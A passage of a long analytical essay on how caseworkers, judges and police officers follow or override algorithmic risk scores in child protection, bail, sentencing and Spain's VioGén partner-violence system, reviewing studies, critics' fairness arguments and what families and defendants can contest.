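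By the tool's standard, the workers' decisions were less accurate than following the score alone. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as correct if neither happened. The score-only rule was right for 51.0 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent.

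The formula for overrides, *E* + *k* − 2*h*, gives a rough estimate of how often workers were right to depart from the rule on this measure. Out of every 100 children, the rule makes 49 errors (*E*). Workers depart from it for about 36 children (*k*) and end up with 53.5 errors, so only about 16 of the 36 departures (*h*), or 44 percent, corrected an error. More than half would have had to do so for workers to make fewer errors than the rule.

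While reviewing calls, workers asked whether there was food in the fridge, whether the children had sheets on their beds, and whether someone dangerous was in the home. These questions concern the next few days, while the tool predicts new reports and foster care over two years. Several workers also said that a new report often means little, for example when a divorced couple keep reporting each other. Foster care is a doubtful measure too, because some children enter it after conflicts with their parents that involve no abuse. One caseworker said that an investigation itself makes removal more likely, since the agency that investigates also removes children.

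The workers' defence is reasonable, but it doesn't prove that they did better by their own standard. Nobody measured whether the children they screened out had food in the fridge a week later. To find out whether a tool and its users protect children, researchers need to measure an outcome that the agency itself doesn't produce.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, used hospital records for this. Their trial of a similar tool in a large Colorado county followed 4,681 children reported between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to review new reports. They could look up a risk score from 1 to 20 for a randomly chosen group of households, but not for the rest.

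This tool gave its users more discretion than Allegheny's. Nobody had to consult it, no score made an investigation mandatory, and the team had to agree on each decision. Team members still wrote down the score in at least 73 percent of the cases where they could see one.

Children in the group with scores later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions involving an injury, or roughly 13 per 100 children instead of 17. Earlier versions of the paper reported a 29 percent reduction. If the tool had no effect, a difference of at least 21 percent would still appear about 7 times in 100, which is above the usual 5 in 100 threshold for statistical significance. The researchers' main measure is an index of six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect, such as injuries, avoidable emergency visits and exposure to drugs. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the group with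 scores, a difference that just meets the threshold.

All six components fell, which is encouraging, but none met the threshold on its own. The researchers specified the six in advance but decided later how to combine them. They also found no clear effect on repeat reports or removals. The trial is therefore moderately good evidence that the tool protected children, but it is much less certain how many children it protected.

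The evidence on inequality is weaker. Harm appeared to decrease most among Black, Hispanic and low-income children and among girls, but the gaps between groups didn't narrow by a statistically significant amount. Grimon and Mills reported a highly significant joint test in earlier versions of the paper, but have withdrawn it because the software ran it incorrectly. Without scores, teams were far more likely to investigate low-risk Black children than other low-risk children, and this difference almost disappeared when teams saw scores. The trial included only 170 Black children, so this result is less important than it would be in a larger sample. The study is also part of a research programme that Rhema Vaithianathan, who led the tool's development, runs with a colleague.

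Most surprisingly, teams with scores didn't investigate more families than teams without them, and didn't shift their investigations towards families with high scores. Both screened in about 30 percent. The tool would have looked useless if judged by how often staff agreed with it.

### Caseworkers talking about the score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of 41 such meetings in Douglas, another Colorado county. The meetings covered 207 reports, and only some of the teams, chosen at random, had access to the scores.

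Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores and disregarded the ones in between. One team couldn't decide whether to investigate a family, looked up the score and got an 8, which matched the team's own uncertainty. Another caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number". Staff had to decide yes or no, but the screen showed no cut-off. It did show the percentage of children at each score who later entered foster care, but the caseworkers talked only about the score. In the Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial, a score of 15 meant a 14 percent chance of removal and a score of 20 meant 48 percent, so it would be a serious mistake to read 15 out of 20 as "probably".

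When a score matched their decision, caseworkers accepted it without question, so they had no chance of discovering when both they and the tool were wrong. When it didn't match, they looked for faults in the tool. They might attribute a high score, such as 19, to old problems that the agency had already investigated, or a low score to a lack of history. Many of these explanations were sensible, because the tool doesn't use the current report. Some were guesses, and others were wrong. For example, caseworkers expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although this tool had no data on it.

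Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a high score. In one, a score of 16 led a team to reconsider a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. In the other, a score of 20 made a caseworker uncomfortable about screening out a report of sexual abuse merely because the child already had an open case. Overall, they found no significant link between scores and decisions.

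Many of the teams never saw a score, so two changes out of 207 reports understates how often seeing one changed a team's mind. The recordings also date from soon after the tool was introduced, when some caseworkers admitted that they hadn't read the training materials. But in both cases where the decision changed, the team seems to have used the score reasonably, as a prompt to look again at a case it had settled too quickly.

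*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) also reports small effects. The data were about 130,000 records from a large county in the western United States where, for technical reasons, teams could see the score only in morning meetings. Access to the score reportedly led teams to investigate slightly fewer low-risk families and to choose a less intrusive kind of inquiry more often, but these effects faded over time. The paper is a draft, and its results for low-risk families change direction depending on the method. Vaithianathan has an interest in the tools' success, which makes her report of small and fading effects more credible than a highly favorable one would be.

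### How a tool can improve decisions that don't follow it

It may seem contradictory that a score could reduce injuries in one county if staff didn't investigate the families it ranked highest. But a risk score predicts how likely a bad outcome is, and an agency with limited staff also needs to know how much a visit would help. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Family | Chance of harm without a visit | Chance of harm with a visit | Children protected per 100 visits |
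|---|---|---|---|
| Long history, investigated last month | 30% | 28% | 2 |
| Little history, mother has just stopped her medication | 15% | 5% | 10 |

The first family has the higher score, but a visit to the second does five times as much good. A team can therefore choose to investigate the second family, despite its lower rank, without doubting the prediction.

A team can also choose better without changing how many high-scoring families it visits. Suppose it visits three of ten families with high scores and three of ten with low scores. If seeing the scores helps it pick the right three in each group, more children will be safe, but it will still visit 30 percent of the high-scoring families.

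Grimon and Mills have evidence that seeing a risk score was associated with better choices about whom to investigate, even though those choices didn't follow the score. Children whom teams screened out had less harm afterwards if the team had seen a score. Among children who were investigated, about 11 percent were found to have an injury when teams had seen scores, compared with 6 percent when they hadn't.

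It is less clear how the score helped. Grimon and Mills suggest that it summarised a long case history, which left the team more time to discuss what had changed. Meeting notes partly support this. Teams with scores were about 4 percentage points more likely to mention custody or other children in the family, and 4 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The benefits came mainly in complicated cases, such as those where the notes recorded uncertainty. But the researchers can't rule out that any number on the screen would have reminded people to consider the family's past.

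The point at which teams learned the score may explain part of the contrast with Douglas County. There, teams discussed the report and reached a view before looking up the score, so they mostly argued against scores that surprised them. In the trial, a team member read out the allegation and then the score before the discussion began. A score heard that early can improve the decision without the team having to change its mind. Neither study varied the order to test this, and an early score could also make people more likely to defer to it when it is wrong.

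Grimon and Mills also considered whether the county should have made investigations mandatory for high scores. Without the tool, some children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out later suffered harm about 0.6 standard deviations above average. With the tool, the figure was 0.1, so a mandatory rule would have added little. The researchers estimate that letting the score alone decide would also have increased investigations of Hispanic and low-income families. Their estimate applies to one county and a rule that nobody tried, but it gives reason to doubt that Allegheny's mandatory label does more good than just showing the score.

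### The critics and the county

Virginia Eubanks, a political scientist, made the best-known case against the Allegheny tool in *Automating Inequality* (2018). She argues that it confuses poverty with bad parenting, because the county holds detailed records on families who rely on public services and few on families who can pay for private ones. A caseworker similarly told Cheng and colleagues that parents with private insurance see private therapists, whose notes never reach the county. The records also contain the decisions of earlier callers, police officers and caseworkers. If those people were too quick to suspect Black families, a model that predicts foster care from their records will partly predict that suspicion.

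The county replies that the tool was never meant to make decisions, and that its leaders have promised never to let it. It also says that for 45 percent of families, receiving benefits is associated with a lower score than similar families get without benefits. That answers the claim that being on welfare always counts against a parent, but not the broader claim, because, as a supervisor observed, families on benefits often have other records that may raise the score. The county removed welfare data from the tool in November 2018 and stopped predicting repeat reports at the same time.

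The county's strongest argument is that screeners also make mistakes and have biases, so refusing to use an accurate tool might itself be unethical. "Accurate" here means good at predicting foster care, the measure in dispute. But Grimon and Mills found that higher scores were also associated with more hospital visits suggestive of maltreatment, so at least in Colorado, such scores don't only reproduce the agency's past behaviour. The critics' point about records still stands, because a score can identify children who are in more danger on average and still overstate the danger in poor families.

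Critics such as Eubanks and the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform, an advocacy group, worry that a county short of money might one day use the score alone to decide which reports to investigate. The evidence from Allegheny supports their view that this would be dangerous, but it also supports the way the county has used the tool so far. Other critics reject the question of whether the score is fair because they think it distracts from whether so many poor and Black families should be investigated at all, which no study of screeners can answer.

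Parents have no part in the screening decision. The caseworker hears the caller's account and decides before anyone has spoken to the family. Nadia's chatbot similarly receives only her account.

### What a parent can see, correct or refuse

When a team screens out a report, the family often never learns of it, as Grimon and Mills note. A parent who gets a visit knows about the report but not necessarily about the score. Sally Ho and Garance Burke of the Associated Press reported in 2022 that Allegheny families and their lawyers weren't allowed to know the score. The county has published the list of variables that the first version used, which is more than many agencies do. But a parent can't learn from that list which entries in her own file raised her score, or whether they are correct.

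Parents have even less chance of correcting the inputs. When the county's software returned zeros instead of real records, no parent could have spotted the mistake, and a family whose score it inflated had no way to request a recalculation. Other people can also add to a family's record without its consent. If an angry former partner phones the hotline repeatedly, each call can become part of the history that caseworkers read and the tool uses.

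Some entries are accurate and permanent. Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, several of them at the American Civil Liberties Union, criticised the tool in 2023 for using variables that record whether someone has *ever* been in the county jail or its public mental health system. A mother who recovered from an addiction ten years ago can't change that history. Pennsylvania lets people appeal when the state lists them as perpetrators of child abuse, but a successful appeal wouldn't remove her treatment records. Her best hope is a caseworker who discounts those records because they are old, as the caseworkers in Douglas County often did.

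Parents also can't opt out of the screening score, because a parent who is hurting a child would be among the first to refuse. But some families stay out of the data behind the score because they can afford private treatment. A parent who can't afford it might hesitate to seek help from a public clinic if she thinks the visit will count against her later, which would be bad for her children too.

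Allegheny does offer an opt-out in Hello Baby, a voluntary programme it launched in 2020 for parents of newborns. It is open to all of them, with more intensive support for families who seem to need it most. To find those families, the county runs a separate model on its records to estimate the chance that a baby will enter foster care by age three. Parents can tell the county not to use their data for this, and those it contacts can turn down the help. The county says it doesn't use the Hello Baby score to decide on investigations.

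The case for letting parents refuse is much stronger here, because nobody has accused them of anything and the programme only offers them support. The county could have gone further and asked for their permission first. An opt-in would probably reach fewer families, and might miss some of those under the most strain. But with an opt-out, the county also scores parents who miss the notice or are too tired after a birth to act on it.

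The opt-out only keeps a family's records out of the Hello Baby model. If someone later phones the hotline about the same baby, the caseworker will still run the screening tool.

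## Bail and sentencing: judges who depart from the algorithm

Child protection workers who override a score can argue that it predicts the wrong thing. American bail judges can less easily make that argument, because the law generally requires them to consider two risks: that a defendant won't return to court, or will commit a crime before trial. That makes bail a good place to test whether people improve on an algorithm by departing from it.

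### What a bail judge sees

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. For each defendant, the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. The scores come from a points system that counts things like age, earlier convictions and pending charges. The software recommends jail for anyone who scores 6 for new-arrest risk, about 16 percent of defendants, and release for everyone else, mostly with regular check-ins.

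The report also contains facts that the software doesn't use, such as the details of the charge, whether the defendant has a home or a phone, and remarks from a pretrial officer. In one example, the software recommended release with in-person check-ins. The officer wanted something harsher, and noted signs of mental illness, a threat to others and that the defendant was already on release for similar charges. Judges generally decided from the report and announced the decision at a video hearing lasting less than five minutes.

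Judges could override the software for any reason, and did so in 18 percent of cases. Out of every 100 defendants, the software recommended releasing about 84. About 10 of those 84 stayed in jail, either because the judge refused release or because they didn't pay bail. But judges also released about 9 of the 16 it would have detained. They released 83 in total, almost as many as the software recommended, but in effect swapped nine low-scoring defendants for nine high-scoring ones. Whether those swaps were wise depends on what the judges knew about the defendants.

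### Why overrides are hard to grade

Nobody can check whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcome (the "label") exists only for the people the judge selected for release.

In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain why it can be wrong to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same score. Judges may react to things that aren't in the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, so the people they jail may differ from the people they release even at the same score. But without any assumption about how jailed defendants would have behaved, researchers can't tell how many judges do worse than the algorithm. When Angelova and colleagues supposed first that no jailed defendant would have offended, and then that every one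 would have, the share of judges who did worse ranged from 0 to 98 percent.

Judges also differ in leniency. A judge who releases 95 percent of defendants would normally see more misconduct than one who releases 70 percent, even if she is better at recognising risk. A fair test has to separate a judge's skill from her leniency.

### Comparing a judge with the algorithm

The solution depends on the court's rota, which assigned people arrested at the same time and place to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. "Misconduct" here means missing a court date or getting arrested again before the case ends.

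1. The researchers took all defendants at or below a certain score and asked how many would commit misconduct if every one of them went free. Many judges released nearly all of them. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people she released, drew a line through the points, and extended it to 100 percent release.
2. They repeated this for other scores. If everyone went free, an estimated 14.7 percent would commit misconduct. Among the 84.5 percent whom the software recommends releasing, the figure is 13.8 percent. Joining these estimates gives the algorithm's misconduct rate at any level of leniency.
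3. They compared each judge's misconduct rate with the algorithm's at her own release rate. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the software does, but prefers to release more of them, gets a difference of zero.
4. They corrected for luck, since a judge with few cases can look very good or very bad by chance, and estimated how many judges were on each side of zero.

The three judges in this table are invented, but the first two rows use the study's estimates.

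| Who chooses the 84.5% to release | Misconduct among those released | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | 13.8% | |
| A random draw | 14.7% | Worse than the algorithm |
| Judge A | 12.5% | Better than the algorithm |
| Judge B | 14.2% | Worse than the algorithm, better than chance |
| Judge C | 16.5% | Worse than both |

Extending the line is the most doubtful step, because it assumes the pattern continues beyond the judges in the data. But when the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge, and considered both the best and worst cases for the remaining defendants, at least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

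### Nine judges out of ten

In the main analysis, 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better. Angelova and colleagues give the same shares in the abstract of the 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* version. On average, defendants' misconduct rates were 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm. The paper also estimates that 69 percent of judges did worse than a random draw, but that figure has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could be anywhere from under half to nearly all.

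Among the people judges released, 15.9 percent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if all defendants had been released. The researchers conclude that the city could have lowered its misconduct rate by releasing everyone. The number of offenders would still have risen, from about 13.2 per 100 defendants to 14.7. Those 1.5 additional offenders would be about 9 percent of the 17 people jailed, which suggests that judges jailed people who were safer than those they released. But if the true rate for all defendants were one percentage point higher, which is within the margin of error, about 15 percent of the jailed group would have offended, nearly the same rate as in the released group.

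Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer. The researchers measured fairness by the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The more accurate judges reduced this gap but didn't eliminate it.

### What the better judges did differently

Both groups of judges overrode the software about equally often, at similar scores, and for defendants who looked alike in the data the software uses. A court therefore couldn't identify its best judges by counting overrides. Years of experience and a law degree didn't predict skill either. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

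The weaker and better judges differed in how they used facts outside the score. The weaker judges were much less likely than the better ones to release someone with no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicts misconduct particularly well. They were more likely to release people with a violent charge against an adult or a warning from the pretrial officer, both of which predict misconduct. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the weaker ones gave more importance to race, and the better ones to mental health, addiction and what the defendant could afford.

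The better judges also set money bail less often and required drug treatment or supervision more often. This complicates the comparison with the algorithm, because a judge who sends a defendant to treatment may reduce the defendant's risk as well as predict it, and treatment isn't among the software's recommendations.

The weaker judges also overreacted to shocking cases. Sometimes a judge hears the case of a defendant who was on pretrial release when police arrested him for murder or another violent felony. Usually a different judge had released him, and his arrest is almost no evidence about the next defendant. Yet over the four shifts after such a case, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points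 for white defendants. The extra detention did not detectably reduce the misconduct rate.

Angelova and colleagues call these explanations suggestive, partly because their "high-skill" group is loosely defined. It contains every judge with less than a 90 percent probability of doing worse than the algorithm, so it includes some who probably did worse. But skill did persist, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

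### Sentencing in Virginia

A sentencing judge has to consider punishment and deterrence as well as risk, so a departure from a risk score may not be a mistake about risk. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia's sentencing tool, which is separate from its pretrial score and was adopted to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Judges rejected 57 percent of the tool's recommendations to divert someone from prison and 27 percent of its recommendations against diversion. They did adjust their sentences to the score, but Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.

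Young defendants gained most clearly from the departures, because they would have received longer sentences if judges had strictly followed the algorithm. Marital status and employment also predicted leniency, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, while Black defendants received longer sentences than the tool's advice implied. Leniency towards young people is easy to defend. They reoffend more often, but many judges consider them less blameworthy, so a judge can believe the prediction and still choose a shorter sentence. The longer sentences for Black defendants have no similar justification.

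Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. In the simulation, fewer people went to prison and reoffending rose slightly, which is close to what Virginia's legislators wanted. But the simulation assumes that imprisoned people would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so it is weaker evidence than the bail study.

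### Race and departures in Kentucky

Kentucky judges were already told whether a defendant was low, moderate or high risk. A June 2011 law added a recommendation not to require money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could override it by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the pretrial officer on the phone. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63 to 67 percent, and would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

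The recommendation still had some effect. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it. Before the law, those just below were 6.1 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. After the law, when only those just below had the recommendation, the gap was 13.7 points. The 7.6-point increase is nearly half of the 16 percent rate just above the cut-off. (In a later abstract, Albright puts the increase at 30 to 40 percent.) Since the predictions hadn't changed, Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges from blame. If a released defendant committed a crime, they could say they had followed the legislature's advice.

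Judges' departures from the algorithm widened the racial gap in money bail. If judges had always followed its recommendations, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because they had higher scores on average. The actual gap was 9.3 points. In Pittsburgh's child protection office, by contrast, departures from a score narrowed the racial gap.

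The Kentucky result has two explanations. The Intercept (2020) quotes Megan Stevenson, a co-author of the Virginia study, as saying that judges treated "moderate risk" as low for white defendants and as higher for Black ones. Albright attributes most of the difference to where defendants live, because judges who see more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for everyone. If Albright is right, teaching each judge to treat equal scores equally would help only a little, and the state would also need to make its courts more consistent with one another.

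### A trial of the Public Safety Assessment

The Public Safety Assessment is a nine-factor pretrial score used in more than 40 American counties. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) evaluated it with a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge received the score only in randomly selected cases.

Another way around selective labels is to choose at random which cases the judge decides with the algorithm's score. In an invented example, 30 of every 100 defendants would reoffend if released, both in the group with scores and in the group without, and the judge jails 20 of every 100 in each. With the score, 20 released defendants reoffend, so 10 of the 20 in jail would have reoffended and the other 10 are jailed needlessly. Without the score, 24 reoffend, so 6 of the 20 in jail would have reoffended and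 14 are jailed needlessly. For every 100 defendants, the score therefore prevents four releases that lead to reoffending and four needless jailings. In practice nobody knows how many defendants would reoffend if all were released, but the difference between the groups would be four whatever that number was, as long as it was the same in both.

In the real trial, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who were given the score followed its recommendation about 70 percent of the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that their error rates for reoffending didn't differ significantly from those of judges who weren't given it, for either sex or any racial group. A later analysis of the same trial compared the recommendations with the decisions of judges who hadn't seen them. It found that following the recommendations alone would have produced more errors than those judges made, mainly by imposing cash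 bail on people who didn't need it.

This is nearly the opposite of the mid-Atlantic result. The tools differ, since the mid-Atlantic city built its own and tested it on its own defendants. The trial also counted cash bail as the harsh decision, whereas Angelova and colleagues looked at who stayed in jail. The trial took place in one county, so its result may reflect local habits. Still, the result rules out any general claim that algorithms beat judges.

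### Should judges lose their discretion?

The first argument for removing judges' discretion is accuracy. If most overrides by most judges lead to worse decisions, a court that forbade overrides could jail fewer people without increasing crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues in which an algorithm cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent, or crime by up to 24.7 percent, while reducing racial disparities.

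Equal treatment is at least as strong an argument for a fixed rule. In the mid-Atlantic city, some judges released just over 70 percent of defendants and others more than 95 percent, although they saw similar people. A fixed rule would stop a defendant's freedom from depending partly on which judge was on duty, and perhaps on what that judge had heard the day before.

Even if a binding rule replaced judges' discretion, somebody would still have to choose its cut-off. Kentucky recommended leniency for scores below 14 out of 24, which covered 90 percent of defendants. Albright calculates that the cut-off would have had to be 4 to match what judges were already doing. The predictions don't determine which number to use, so legislators or the tool's designers would have to decide instead of judges. That may be an improvement, because they would have to make the choice openly and for everyone.

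The objection that judges have aims beyond prediction is decisive in sentencing, where they may lawfully consider youth or blame, but weaker in bail, where the law excludes most other aims. Angelova and colleagues also tested whether judges appeared to do worse than the algorithm only because they worried more about serious crimes. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91 percent of judges still did worse.

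Critics also distrust the data. One told Government Technology that if police arrest Black Americans far more often than white Americans for similar crimes, the disparity will affect the algorithm. It would also affect any study that counts new arrests as failures. But the mid-Atlantic results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which depend much less on policing. That supports the finding about judges' accuracy, but it doesn't make a score fair if the score adds points for arrests that others would have escaped.

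A judge who must follow the software can't be held accountable for the result, and the defendant has nobody to persuade. Judges with discretion can also avoid accountability by using a recommendation to deflect blame. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess model a related danger, where a recommendation becomes the default and a judge hesitates to overrule a high-risk assessment because doing so has a downside for her.

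### Limits short of a ban

A court could restrict only harsh overrides. A judge could still release someone against the software's advice, but would need written reasons or a colleague's agreement to jail someone with a low score. In the mid-Atlantic city, this would affect about 10 in every 100 defendants. If they resemble other low-scoring defendants, one or two of the ten would commit misconduct if released. The rule would also apply to most of the overreaction after shocking cases, which mainly involved jailing low-scoring people. It would not prevent risky releases. Kentucky's experience also suggests that requiring a two-word reason does little to restrain judges.

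The data don't support taking discretion away from only the weakest judges. Although the 62 judges averaged about 610 cases each over more than three years, the researchers consider most individual estimates too noisy to rely on. Another option is to let an algorithm decide certain kinds of cases. Using Kleinberg's data, Ashesh Rambachan found that an algorithm improved results when it took over only the kinds of cases in which judges made systematic mistakes. When it took over every case, the outcome depended on how much weight one gives to crime and to detention.

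Angelova and colleagues suggest regular feedback on released defendants who went on to commit misconduct, so that judges learn which facts matter. On its own, this could make judges harsher, because they would hear about their bad releases but not about the people they jailed unnecessarily. Feedback should at least include released defendants who returned to court as required. The researchers also propose adding the facts that good judges use to the algorithm, which would help only if officers record them reliably.

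The evidence on bail is strong enough to justify making it harder for judges to jail low-scoring defendants, if the court has tested its tool locally. It doesn't justify making every recommendation binding. Restricting judges in sentencing, even in this limited way, would need a separate argument about what punishment is for.

### What a defendant can contest

A defendant can most easily challenge the facts behind the score. Kentucky's points were public, so a lawyer could recalculate the total and show that a conviction belonged to someone else or that the client did have a local address. But Kentucky's judges usually decided by phone without the defendant present, and in the mid-Atlantic city the decision generally came before the hearing. So the challenge often has to wait for a later request to change the bail, when the client may already have spent days in jail.

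An entry that is true but misleading is harder to challenge. Kentucky's score counted the lack of a permanent address as a risk. Shameka Parrish-Wright of the Bail Project, a charity, told The Intercept that her homeless clients return to court with the organisation's help. A judge can take that help into account but the points system can't, which is a practical reason to keep some discretion.

Challenging the formula is harder when a company keeps it secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial tool, at sentencing. The court reasoned that the defendant, Eric Loomis, could check his own answers and the public records behind the score, even though he couldn't see how the company weighted them. But it required written warnings about the tool's limits and held that the score couldn't determine whether someone goes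 to prison or for how long.

When a judge jails a defendant despite a low score, the defendant's lawyer can cite the score as evidence in his favour and ask what the judge knew that outweighed it. In the mid-Atlantic city, where judges could override the algorithm for any reason, the defendant might never get a specific answer to dispute.

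## Partner violence in Spain and unemployment in Poland: scores that officials almost never changed

Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode their software in 18 percent of cases. Officials in Spain and Poland could also change the scores their systems produced, but rarely did. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to score a woman's risk of further violence from a partner or former partner she has reported. Polish job centres used a scoring system from 2014 to decide what help an unemployed person could get. An official who almost never changes a score may be checking each one and agreeing with it, or may not be checking at all.

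### How VioGén scores a woman's risk

VioGén began in 2007 and covers Spain except for Catalonia and the Basque Country. When a woman reports violence, a police officer fills in a questionnaire before the woman leaves the station. The officer is supposed to compare her account with other sources, such as witnesses and police records. Gabinete de Coordinación y Estudios' *Guía de procedimiento 2020* (2020), the Interior Ministry's guide for officers, lists 35 indicators, including threats, the use of weapons, extreme jealousy, the man's suicidal thoughts, and the woman's belief that he could kill her.

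The software gives each indicator a weight, adds up the weights of those that are present, and converts the total into a risk level. It doesn't learn from new cases. Since 2019, it has also run a second calculation to detect signs of lethal violence, and the result can move a woman from one of the lower levels to medium or high.

| Risk level | Points on an earlier form | Share of active cases, 2021 | Longest gap between routine reviews, 2025 rules |
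|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Over 45.3 | 0.02% | 72 hours |
| High | 34.7 to 45.3 | 0.83% | 7 days |
| Medium | 21.9 to 34.7 | 12.02% | 30 days |
| Low | 9.4 to 21.9 | 41.82% | 60 days, or 90 without court measures |
| Not appreciated | Up to 9.4 | 45.30% | Level abolished |

The points and shares come from Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, had no access to the system's code or data and relied on published research, public records and interviews. It reports that the designers set the cut-offs partly to fit the resources available for protection. A woman's level therefore depends on how much protection the police can provide as well as how much danger she is in.

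Police must take certain measures at each risk level. Under the 2019 protocol, these ranged from occasional contact with the woman when her risk was low to permanent surveillance when it was extreme. Officers also agree a personal safety plan with her, which may include blocking the man's calls or installing an app that alerts the police.

### The officer's power to change the result

After calculating the level, the software asks the officer whether he agrees. An officer who disagreed could choose the level he thought right and give his reasons, according to *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a handbook that VioGén's own team wrote in about 2018. The handbook reports that officers agreed about 95 percent of the time.

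Eticas gives the same figure, but both sources took it from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, so the audit doesn't independently confirm the official number. The figure also predates the current questionnaire. At one point Eticas says that 95 percent of officers left the score alone, but the 95 percent refers to scores. If officers changed 5 percent of scores, most of them may have done so occasionally, or a few may have done so frequently.

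The ministry's 2020 guide allows officers to raise the result but not lower it, so this rule probably arrived with the 2019 protocol. A court case shows why the ministry might have wanted it. On 30 September 2020, Spain's National Court ruled against the Interior Ministry over the Civil Guard's poor protection of a woman (del Pozo Pérez, 2023). The algorithm had rated her risk as low, and officers had reduced it to "not appreciated" without making further inquiries.

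### A woman scored at low risk

On 11 January 2022, Lobna Hemid's husband broke a wooden shoe rack in their flat near Madrid and beat her with one of the pieces. She told police that he regularly punched and kicked her. VioGén rated her risk as low, and he killed her later that year. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a syndicated New York Times investigation, describes her case.

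At least 247 women have been killed since 2007 after a VioGén assessment. According to the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, a review of 98 killings found that 55 of the women had a score of negligible or low risk.

That is a terrible number. The system missed more than half of the deaths, but it did identify a more dangerous group. About 87 percent of active cases were in the bottom two levels in 2021, compared with 56 percent of the women in the review. If those shares are roughly comparable, women at the higher levels were about five times as likely to be killed as women at the lower ones, even though they had more protection.

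The Interior Ministry's guide defends the assessments as estimates of probability rather than predictions of the future. It also advises caution about the calculation for lethal violence, because such estimates are difficult. And it says the result doesn't rest on the algorithm alone, since officers can correct it. The first two points are fair. The third depends on whether officers are willing to make corrections, and the ministry's own team reported that officers agreed with the software 95 percent of the time.

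A low risk level can also influence people outside the police. Stefany González Escarraman went to the police in 2016 after her husband had punched and choked her, and her recorded risk was negligible. A judge could have acted as a second check on that result, but instead cited it, along with her husband's lack of a criminal record, when refusing her a restraining order. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death.

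A higher score doesn't guarantee safety either. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that Lina died in a fire at her home and that police arrested her former partner over it. Raising her score would have helped only if the extra measures had kept him away.

### What changed in 2025

The current rules are in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), an Interior Ministry order that took effect on 30 June 2025. It still lets officers raise a score but not lower it, and says they should base any increase on signs the questionnaire doesn't cover. Officers can therefore add what they know about a woman's situation, but aren't meant to replace the software's weights with their own.

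The biggest change to the levels is that "not appreciated" has been removed. According to the order, the name was misleading because some women at that level later suffered assaults that could be serious. Women who would have been placed there now count as low risk and get at least the measures for that level. This partly answers victims' organisations which, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, regard a low score as nonsense because reporting a violent man is dangerous in itself. But most women will still be at the lowest level, which is now called low risk.

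Officers still have other ways to reduce supervision. They can complete the first questionnaire several times within 72 hours, and only the last version goes to the court. The repeats are meant to replace "don't know" answers with better information, but an officer who thinks the risk level is too high could also change a doubtful "yes". Like the changed employment entries that Riley found in Virginia, this wouldn't appear as an override. Officers can also close a low-risk case if no court measures are in force and they judge that the conditions for another attack are absent, but they must first contact the woman at least once and reassess her risk.

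The woman gets more information than the families in Allegheny do. Officers must tell her the risk level and the most important indicators behind it. Only 35 percent of women knew their score, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. If something important is missing, she can report it, and new information that might affect her risk requires a new assessment. She can also give up police protection by refusing it repeatedly, but only if her risk is low or medium and no court measures are in force.

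### What a one-way override does to errors

An officer who can only raise scores can correct those that are too low, but not those that are too high. Raising a score that was already right makes it too high.

In an invented example with two risk levels, the software assesses 100 women and rates the risk too low for 12 and too high for 8. An officer would raise ten scores, six of them correctly, and lower ten others, five of them correctly.

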